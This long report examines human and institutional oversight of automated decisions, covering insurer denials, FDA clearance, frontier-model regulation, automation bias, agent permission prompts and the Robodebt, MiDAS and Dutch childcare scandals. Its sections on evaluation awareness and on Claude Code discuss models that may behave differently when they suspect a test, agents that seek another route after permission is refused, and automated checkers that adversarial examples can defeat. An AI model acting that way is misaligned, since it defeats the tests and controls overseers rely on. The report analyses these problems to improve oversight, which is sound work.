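Review by a clinician who works for the insurer is not independent. California's SB 1120 sets no minimum time for reading a file and does not make insurers publish how often clinicians overrule the software, so it would be hard to tell a clinician who agreed to every proposed denial without considering it from one who considered each case and found the software right. After a denial, a patient in California can ask for an independent medical review, and its decision binds the insurer. Neither protection covers everyone, because federal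 law keeps states from regulating the health plans that many large employers fund themselves.

### Clearing a device that keeps changing

In the United States, a company must normally get permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell an AI program for reading X-rays. Most AI medical devices go through a route called 510(k), in which the company shows, often without a new clinical trial, that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The highest-risk devices need full approval, which requires stronger evidence of safety and effectiveness.

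Software can change after clearance in a way that a hip implant cannot. Since 2022 a federal statute has therefore let companies submit a "predetermined change control plan" with their application. According to the FDA's guidance, a plan for an AI device has three parts:

- a description of the changes the company intends to make, such as retraining the program on images from new scanners;
- a protocol for developing and testing each change, including the results it must achieve;
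- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. A significant change outside the plan needs a new application. The EU has a similar exception for planned changes, but the provider of an Annex III system usually accepts its own plan.

After a device is sold, its manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions within 30 days, or within five working days if it must act quickly to prevent serious harm to the public. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Individual doctors may report but do not have to. The FDA can respond with a warning or a recall, which gives it more options than a Dutch committee has, but only if someone first connects a missed tumour with the program that read the scan.

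In 2016 Congress exempted some medical software from FDA clearance. The exemption covers programs that give clinicians recommendations, if the clinician can independently review the reasons for them and the program meets other conditions, such as not analysing medical images. Congress therefore relied on clinicians to check each case instead of the FDA checking the system. If clinicians follow the recommendations without reviewing the reasons, neither check happens.

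*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes comparable rules for AI that US government agencies use themselves. These agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their latest inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". Under the proposal, each system would have a dossier on its purpose, testing, monitoring and versions. An update that in effect changed the rule an agency applies would require a new public procedure. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly.

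Caputo argues that one evaluation can often serve many decisions, so the cost of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of decisions. This is the main attraction of system-level approval, because no national committee could read millions of files. But even an accurate audit provides little information about any one person's case. If a system is right 99% of the time, 10,000 people in every million still get a wrong decision, and the audit does not identify them.

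### Letting governments block frontier models

No US law requires permission to release a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems). Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants that to change. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June 2026 he compared such models with cars, airplanes and drugs, and wrote that their release "should be blocked or reversed" if they fail high safety standards.

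Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, and sets out five principles for legislation instead. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
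- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test each model for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees.
- A much more capable model would have to wait before helping to build its successors.
- The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

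The government could block a model's training, its use inside the company that develops it, or its release. This would be system-level approval, and one decision could cover billions of later answers and actions that no outsider would read. It would also start earlier than device clearance, which comes before sale. That matters if a model could do damage while only its developer's staff are using it.

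In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) describe a proposal to wait 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days voluntarily. Like Spain's 15 days between requests for assisted dying, such a wait only helps if someone uses the time to check.

A power to block a decision differs from a requirement for prior approval when the authority is slow to respond. In Spain, a patient can treat a commission's silence as a refusal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework with the opposite default. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate each model before release, but it could not stop the release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the check would be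 only as strong as the centre's staff and tools. If the centre were understaffed, models could be released before it had finished evaluating them.

A blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would require the government to go to court to block or halt a system. That protects companies from arbitrary decisions, but the system might already be in use while the government makes its case. Amodei addresses the same worry about arbitrary decisions by asking for a well-defined administrative process without secret judgement calls.

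David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they govern. He argues that large developers could afford the fixed costs of testing, but makers of small custom models could not. VandeHei and Allen reply that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, especially those that anyone can download and alter.

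A threshold would answer part of Sacks's objection. ARI's blueprint covers only a handful of developers, based partly on how much computation they used in training. But nobody tests the models of the small developers that a threshold exempts. A legislature has to choose between these risks, and the choice depends on how dangerous small models are.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to who is making the proposal. Responding to Amodei's first essay on the subject, in September, Karpf agreed that an unregulated race is dangerous but asked whether the industry should police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A leader can gain from rules that slow everyone down. Amodei himself now writes that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution. His company's interest is a good reason for people without one to set the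 thresholds and tests, though it does not show that the plan is wrong.

### When the system may recognise the test

An approval based on tests assumes that a system will behave in use as it did in the tests. That is reasonable for a program that reads X-rays, because it cannot distinguish a test image from a patient's. It is less reasonable for recent general-purpose models, which can often distinguish a test from real use, or at least raise the possibility that they are being tested.

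The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests frontier models before release. In one such test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it might be under evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings of 2 December 2026. The figure does not measure how often the model believed it was being evaluated or acted on that belief.

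Anthropic measured something closer to whether a model acts on its awareness of being tested. Investigators examined the model's internal workings in transcripts of behavioural tests, and a judge scored how clearly that awareness was connected to a choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 passed the threshold, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic published almost nothing on whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a regulator does not know how far to discount a good test result.

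A worst-case calculation shows how much it could matter. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one run out of 100 when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it never suspected anything, a regulator who ran 1,000 tests would almost certainly catch the problem. If it suspected a test in 96% of runs, only 40 would be informative, and the chance of seeing no dangerous behaviour at all would be:

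0.99^40 = 0.67, or 67%

The regulator would then probably approve the model because of its 1,000 clean results. No evidence shows that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way. A model might also act the same whether or not it suspects a test, or it might suspect tests so often in ordinary use that it behaves well there too.

In 2015 US authorities revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions in normal driving. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software deliberately, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so its developer may have no deliberate act to admit. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that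 models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Measuring behaviour in normal use is the obvious remedy for AI as well, and no test before release can do it. A Dutch doctor cannot behave well only for the inspection, because a committee reads every reported case. But checks during use are getting harder too. In AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch an AI system misbehaving are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

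## How well people check AI recommendations before acting

Even if tests before release cannot show how a system will behave in use, a person can check each output before acting on it. This works only if the person can recognise a wrong output and is willing to reject it. Recent experiments and company records suggest that people often accept wrong outputs, though experts who form their own opinion first do better.

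### Experiments with wrong advice

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. Some also had access to AI advice, which the researchers had arranged to be almost always wrong. The table gives the results of one experiment, in which some participants won money for correct answers and lost money for wrong ones.

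| Condition | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% |

People with AI advice almost stopped admitting that they did not know, and got fewer answers right. They also felt more confident. In another experiment, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 when AI was available and no money was at stake. Having money at stake made people ask the AI less often and answer more accurately, but they still did worse than people without AI.

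Participants could not see the film, so the experiments measure willingness to admit ignorance more than skill at checking. A reviewer whose file contains too little information may similarly approve a case that should be sent back.

Experts seem harder to mislead when they commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, then saw an AI system's estimate. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), experts abandoned a correct answer after wrong advice, while in only 29 they corrected a mistake after right advice. The 560 assessments include those where the AI was right, so the experts accepted more than 7% of the wrong advice. Time pressure did not make them follow wrong advice more often, but when they did follow it under time pressure, their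 errors were larger.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) also asked people to answer before seeing the AI's advice. Members of the public switched to a wrong AI answer in 9% of trials, and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, did so in 3.9%. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake, rejecting correct AI advice.

Earlier research also found a difference between experts and other people. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all used experts doing tasks from their own field. Many of the others used online workers who had no stake in the answer and earned more by working fast. But experts can show the bias too. In a 2023 trial cited by Bauer, automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors that 40 clinicians made when they looked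 for a torn knee ligament on scans with AI assistance.

Concern that human checks might make decisions worse predates today's AI systems. In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release. People who saw an algorithm's risk score predicted better than those who did not, but worse than the algorithm alone. The score also raised their estimates more for Black defendants than for white ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as evidence that human oversight can add errors and bias. In newer experiments, the amount of automation bias depends heavily on who does the checking and how.

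### Refusing claims in bulk

Expert review is of little use if the expert doesn't read the file. In March 2023 ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, and The Capitol Forum reported on how the health insurer Cigna refused some claims. Its software, PxDx, checked each test or treatment against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would cover it. If the patient's diagnosis was not on the list, a Cigna doctor signed the refusal. A former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit." According to internal documents, the doctors refused over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months.

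At that average speed, 121,000 refusals would take about 40 hours. Reading each file for five minutes would take about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work.

Cigna called the coverage a gross mischaracterisation. It says PxDx simply matches codes, without algorithms or AI, and covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. The software automatically pays 94% of the claims it reviews, and the treating doctor can resubmit a refused claim with a corrected code. Because the review takes place after treatment, the company says it does not deny anyone care.

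Whether a program counts as AI matters little here, because a doctor who signs off on its refusals has the same task either way. Cigna's other points are stronger. If the rule is simple and the codes don't match, a longer look might rarely change the answer. But then the rule makes the decision, and the doctor's signature adds no real check.

One patient's appeal suggests that reading the medical record can change a decision. Cigna refused to pay for Nick van Terheyden's $350 vitamin D test, and a second company doctor upheld the refusal. An outside doctor then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. In one document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx refusal.

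Patients sued, and in March 2025 a judge at the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of their case proceed (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). At that stage a judge has to assume that the patients' factual claims are true. The insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director, and the judge rejected the idea that an algorithm could decide as long as a medical director "pushes the button". He added that, as alleged, doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm. On this reasoning, the time a reviewer spends can be evidence of who really made the decision.

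The judge dismissed other parts of the case. Three of the six patients could not pursue their complaints about PxDx because they had no evidence against Cigna's statement that it had not used PxDx on their claims. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an algorithm. No court has decided whether the patients' account is true. The parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) gives a trial date of November 2027.

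Employers can also discourage careful checking in ordinary reviews. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, a Cigna doctor who found mistakes in files that nurses had prepared. In one, a nurse had listed a newborn's mother as the patient, which would almost certainly have led to a refusal. Day said her bosses told her to work faster and warned that she might lose her job. This is only one former employee's account, but it describes a pressure that most experiments leave out.

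### Approving what an AI agent wants to do

AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands on a computer, often ask permission before they act. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, did this by default for a long time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Their 3% refusal rate is close to that of Spain's euthanasia commissions and just as hard to interpret by itself, because most commands are probably safe.

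Anthropic tested how often people stop a dangerous command by having 1,053 professional testers do coding work without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt contained a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no real effect. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). They refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

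Anthropic was testing auto mode, an automated checker it sells, and had an interest in showing that people perform badly. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, but they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. The figure for ordinary users could be higher or lower than 13.6%, but it would have to be several times higher for their approval to be a reliable safeguard.

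Many users let AI agents run commands without checking each one. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not explain what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script contains.

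A long record of approvals is poor evidence that a user trusts the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues that it may instead reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often, so experience does not simply make people careless. They may be following the work as a whole and stepping in when it goes wrong, which could be a better use of their attention than reading every command.

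### How many cases one person can check

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the limit on careful review as a simple inequality:

number of cases × time needed for each ≤ reviewers' available time

When an office breaks this limit, reviewers must skip cases or read them less thoroughly. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get less time for each application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

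Suppose an AI system recommends 1,000 decisions a day and each takes five minutes to check. A reviewer with seven working hours can check 84 cases a day, so the office needs 12 reviewers. If it has only four, they can spend about 1 minute 40 seconds on each case.

Reviewers who have enough time may still not pay attention. The next table shows how often a reviewer who checks 84 cases a day would see a wrong recommendation.

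| System's error rate | One wrong case in every | Average time between wrong cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 cases | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 2% | 50 cases | Just over 4 hours |
| 1% | 100 cases | Just over a working day |
| 0.1% | 1,000 cases | About 12 working days |
| 0.01% | 10,000 cases | Almost six months |

No one has established an error rate below which reviewers stop noticing mistakes. As a rough guide, Anthropic's testers caught only one in 20 dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts. If reviewers in this office did the same, they would miss most errors once the system's error rate fell below about 2%. This is a guess, because reading a file for five minutes may hold attention better than clicking through prompts. The testers may also have missed commands because they were tired or hurried, not just because they were unused to seeing danger.

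A more accurate system can be safer overall even if it makes its reviewers less alert. If a system is wrong in 5% of 1,000 cases and reviewers catch half of the errors, 25 wrong decisions get through. If it is wrong in 0.5% and they catch one error in 20, about five do. But almost all of the safety in the second case comes from the system's accuracy, so if an update made it less accurate, reviewers would miss most of the added errors.

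### Ways to keep reviewers alert

Evidence on whether remedies work is limited. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies on accountability for language models and found that researchers had argued for most of the proposed mechanisms without measuring their effects.

Asking people to judge a case before they see the AI's answer is the best supported of the common proposals. In the two studies that did this, people gave up a correct answer or switched to a wrong one in less than a tenth of the cases counted. Neither result shows how the same people would have done if they had seen the AI's answer first, and the film experiments differed in too many other ways to serve as a comparison. The method also saves little time, because the reviewer still has to do the whole task. An office could reserve it for its most serious decisions or for a random sample.

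Planting known errors among real cases, which the Dutch committees could do to measure how many breaches they miss, would also mean that reviewers see errors more often. If a system is wrong once in 1,000 cases, planting an error in one of every 50 would raise the number a reviewer sees from one every 12 days to about two a day. Anthropic used its planted command only to measure how many people caught it, so its study does not show that planted errors make people more alert. Reviewers might also learn to recognise the fakes, and the office must make sure nobody acts on a planted case.

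Requiring reviewers to give written reasons only when they disagree with the AI could discourage them from correcting its mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested labels and were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort. Reviewers who must write a paragraph to reject a recommendation but only click to accept it have the same reason to let errors through. Requiring a reason for either decision would make the effort more equal, although a reviewer could have another AI write it.

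The most direct way to prevent overload is to limit the number of cases. Naito proposes capping how much material enters review, based on countable features such as the length of a patent application. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by only 2.6 years, whereas a cap slows the growth. The proposal is theoretical, and a cap makes some people wait. In Naito's simulations, a cap gained a median of three years over better supervision alone.

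*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes tools that also reduce the number of decisions people make, by asking them to approve an agent's whole plan or by interrupting only when the agent tries to leave a restricted area. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. This suggests that they read plans more closely, but they may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because it is dangerous. Approving a plan also doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another route when a user refuses permission. It suggests telling users whether they could undo an action, so that they can save their attention for permanent ones.

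A second AI can read everything first and pass on only what looks risky. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and did no worse in long sessions. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, then tested the checker with examples designed to defeat it. After Anthropic improved the checker, the share of these examples it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

Adding a person to the AI checker, auto mode, would have helped very little. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught just six of those. Together they would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. The testers caught 5% of the commands that auto mode missed but 13.6% of all 1,053, so the two checks were not independent. A person who reads only the cases that the AI flags might do better than these testers, because more of those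 cases would be dangerous, but nobody would then check the cases that the AI failed to flag.

Naito objects that an AI checker must itself be checked, and that a person who relies on it certifies something nobody has reviewed. Checking a sample of the AI's work would partly answer this objection, as it would for a human reviewer. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is sensible if they read a few important requests carefully, though the experiment did not test this.

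### Can a weak check do more harm than good?

An imperfect check may still be better than none. The testers who stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands stopped 143 that would have gone through without a reviewer. If one of those would have destroyed a company's only copy of its records, stopping it would have been worth a few thousand tedious clicks. A named reviewer also gives people someone to question when a decision looks wrong.

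However, reviewers make mistakes of their own. Suppose a system makes 10,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 14 of the errors but also overturns 1% of the correct recommendations leaves 185 wrong decisions, almost twice as many as with no reviewer. But one kind of mistake can do much more harm than the other. Blocking a safe command wastes a few minutes, while allowing a destructive one may do permanent damage.

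False reassurance is harder to measure. In 2022 Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, and that the policies help justify the use of flawed algorithms. He wanted agencies to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn that poor oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent.

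Green's objection is strongest when an organisation uses a system only because a person will check its decisions. It is weaker when the organisation would use the system anyway and a mistaken refusal does little harm. In that case, even a poor reviewer is worth having, as long as nobody accepts a less reliable system because a person will sign off its decisions.

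## Automated decisions whose errors surfaced late

When nobody properly checks an automated decision beforehand, someone has to find its errors afterwards. Governments in Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan each used automated systems to pursue thousands of people wrongly for debt or fraud. The systems kept running for years, even though people in all three places could object and many did.

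Only the Dutch system used machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past cases. The Australian and Michigan systems applied fixed rules that people had written. Their errors should have been easier to find, because anyone with access to a fixed rule can read it and work through an example.

### The same arithmetic in Australia and Michigan

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, popularly called Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of social security. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the program took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the period and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the figures differed, the person had to explain why, and anyone who failed to do so owed a debt.

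Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year. She then earns nothing for 13 fortnights, claims benefits and correctly reports no income. The program would calculate her fortnightly income as:

13 × A$1,000 ÷ 26 = A$500

It would then treat her as having hidden A$500 in each fortnight when she was on benefits.

Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, explains that before Robodebt, officials reviewed the most suspicious discrepancies by hand and often asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt, officials had little or no part in most cases. The department also assumed that the overpayment was the person's fault and added a 10% fee. According to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*, the government had hoped to use AI but chose fixed rules after a national research agency warned that the data might not be good enough.

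From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's MiDAS system decided, without effective human oversight, whether people claiming unemployment benefit had committed fraud. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a federal appeal decided in 2019, the claimants said that the program, much like Robodebt, spread a person's earnings over a whole quarter and then treated an honest report of no income in some weeks as fraud. It sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used, and found fraud if no answer came within ten days. The penalty could be four times the overpayment. According to records described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, the program also often accused people without having all the information it needed, because of a problem with importing data.

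MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, and the state found that 93% of those it first reviewed were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The program had decided those cases by itself. In 2017 the agency reviewed the cases that involved staff and reversed 44% of them. Staff may have handled a different mix of cases, so the difference between the two rates doesn't measure how much they helped, but their involvement clearly did not make a finding reliable. In total, MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people.

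### A Dutch model that chose whom to check

The Dutch tax office pays parents a benefit towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and officials checked those with the highest scores. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that one of the model's factors had been whether the applicant was a Dutch national. Officials could not see why an application had scored highly, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). A person still made each decision, but the model influenced who came under suspicion.

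The model explains only part of the scandal, because the harm began years before the model was introduced. *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (DutchNews, 2024) reports that between 2004 and 2019 parents had to repay their entire benefit, sometimes over the smallest mistakes. The tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. According to *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (NL Times, 2020), a parliamentary inquiry in 2020 found that the office had stopped benefits without giving reasons and had treated dual nationality as suspicious.

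An audit of the model could have exposed its use of nationality. It would probably have missed the worst problem, that officials demanded full repayment for a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Those demands came from how the tax office and the courts interpreted the law. A more accurate model would have found more parents with small mistakes, and the repayment demands would have ruined them financially too.

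### Hundreds of rulings against Robodebt

In-house government lawyers warned officials in late 2014, before Robodebt began, that averaging did not fit the law, which required using the income a person had actually received each fortnight. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely said that how income was assessed would not change.

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, then repeatedly questioned the legal basis for averaging. According to Kyrou, a judge who was the tribunal's president at the time, it did so in 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 and accepted averaging in about 114 others. The tribunal therefore questioned averaging in about 79% of the cases where it considered the issue.

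The government raised unlawful debts against about 433,000 people, so the 431 decisions amount to about one for every thousand people, the same rate at which Dutch committees object to euthanasia cases. In Australia, the rate was this low even though the method was unlawful almost every time the department used it alone. The two rates are not equivalent, because the Dutch committees read every report and the tribunal saw only the people who appealed. But an agency that counted successful appeals as a share of all its decisions would have seen a tiny error rate, even though an alarming share of the appeals succeeded.

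These rulings did not stop the scheme, because the tribunal did not publish first-level decisions and each one settled only one person's debt. In March 2017 one member, Professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaging was unlawful. He had asked the department to address specific legal questions, but its written submissions skipped two of them and did not consider whether averaging was lawful. The department did not appeal against his decision or mention it in later cases. An appeal would have gone to the tribunal's second level, which usually published its decisions. In May 2018 an internal recommendation was not to appeal in one case because doing so would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

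Court cases could end without a ruling too. Madeleine Masterton sued in February 2019, but her case ended when the department reduced her debt to zero. The department also wiped Deanna Amato's debt, but she continued her case. In November 2019, 32 months after Carney's ruling, the government conceded that her debt had been invalid and stopped raising debts by averaging alone. Cancelling a disputed debt is fair to the person who sued, but it can keep a court from ruling on whether other people's debts are valid.

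In Michigan too, most appeals went against the agency. State auditors found in February 2016 that the fraud finding was upheld in only 8% of them, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). They later found that the agency's notices were so poor that many people could not appeal in time. Lawyers and claimants were publicly criticising the system by August 2015, when the agency stopped letting it decide fraud cases by itself.

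A high success rate on appeal is therefore a useful early warning, but a low one can be misleading. The highest Dutch administrative court accepted the tax office's all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019, so parents who appealed had little chance of winning. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024) reported that the second parliamentary inquiry concluded the judiciary had offered no protection. The scandal came out through parents and their lawyer, a 2017 report by the national ombudsman, journalists, and members of parliament who kept asking questions.

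In all three systems, the accused also had to prove the accusation wrong. Australians had to find payslips that could be years old, and MiDAS reassessed claims from six earlier years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*. Dutch parents had to answer accusations that nobody had explained. People who were ill, had moved house or had lost the paperwork might not reply, and in Australia and Michigan the program treated a missing reply as proof of the accusation. Agencies that rely on complaints will hear least from these people.

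### Reviewers who relied on the agency

Robodebt also had internal reviewers, but the official who ran the department's reviews told a royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, that she had never read Carney's ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). A ruling on the legality of every averaged debt could therefore go unread by the person responsible for rechecking those debts, though she might not have stopped the scheme even if she had read it.

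In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, opened an inquiry into the scheme on his own initiative. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* found that a senior official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled that inquiry. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, the royal commission concluded that the ombudsman, the tribunal and two other oversight bodies had not hindered the scheme.

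The royal commission could obtain documents and question witnesses, and its findings changed how the courts saw the case. In 2021 the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement of A$112 million in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*. The judge found little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and wrote that one should usually prefer a "stuff-up" to a conspiracy as an explanation. The commission then made thousands of documents public, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Claimants used them to allege that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. In June 2026 the court set aside the first settlement, with both sides' consent, and approved a much larger one. The new allegations never went to trial, so the settlement does not prove them.

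An independent reviewer who sees only what the agency hands over is in much the same position as a Dutch euthanasia committee reading the doctor's own account. The agency also has more reason than the doctor to hide an error, because admitting one can undo hundreds of thousands of decisions.

Australia has since replaced the tribunal. Under the new law, as Kyrou describes it, the new tribunal:

- must publish decisions that involve significant legal conclusions or have significant implications for policy;
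- can compel an agency to attend a hearing;
- must tell ministers about systemic problems it finds in its cases.

The law also revived a council that monitors administrative decisions. The government had stopped funding the council in the 2015–16 budget, which also introduced Robodebt. Kyrou, who had an interest in the new tribunal's success, believed that with these powers the tribunal would have acted by March 2017. He acknowledged that the department could still have avoided a ruling by offering to settle. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also recommended that the government consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions. Such audits would not depend on anyone appealing.

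### Repair and punishment

The table compares the three cases. The Australian figure includes everyone against whom the government raised an unlawful debt, some of whom did owe a smaller amount.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Fixed rules | Machine learning chose some cases to check | Fixed rules |
| Who decided | Mostly the program | Officials | Mostly the program |
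| People affected | About 433,000 | Tens of thousands | About 40,000 |
| How long it lasted | 4 years 4 months | About 15 years, with the model from 2013 | 1 year 10 months |
| Main repair | Refunds and up to A$660.5 million in settlements | Usually at least €30,000 for each recognised parent | Refunds and a US$20 million settlement |
| Consequences for officials | Findings of misconduct, no prosecutions | Cabinet resigned, no prosecutions | Director reassigned |

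Australia had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 people and promised to refund it. *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (Garbutt-Young) reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million under the new settlement. The last individual payments are due in July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that Michigan's settlement covers about 3,000 people and that a court approved it in January 2024. The agency had stopped the automatic findings more than eight years earlier.

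These wrong debts did harm that refunds could not reverse. The Australian judge referred to many documented deaths connected with Robodebt, and the new settlement covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after such a death. In the Netherlands, courts removed 3,104 children from families affected by the scandal, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024). The debts did not necessarily cause every removal. Of 722 families who had asked for help by early 2024, 23 had their children back.

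Correcting errors late can also produce new ones. NL Times (2026), citing the newspaper NRC, reported that about 20,000 Dutch parents may have received compensation they were not entitled to. The government had assumed that its records of letters to parents were incomplete, so it believed parents who said they had never received one. The ministry did not explicitly deny the report, but said it could not tell how many payments were wrong without reassessing every file. Giving parents the benefit of the doubt was reasonable after years of treating them as cheats, though better records would have made it less necessary.

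Few officials faced consequences. The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people over Robodebt and found that two, Wilson and Mark Withnell, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had misled officials who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. The commission referred neither to prosecutors, because there was too little admissible evidence and key admissions they made to the commission can't be used in a criminal trial. An inquiry that can compel people to talk may therefore reveal more about what went wrong but leave prosecutors with less evidence they can use.

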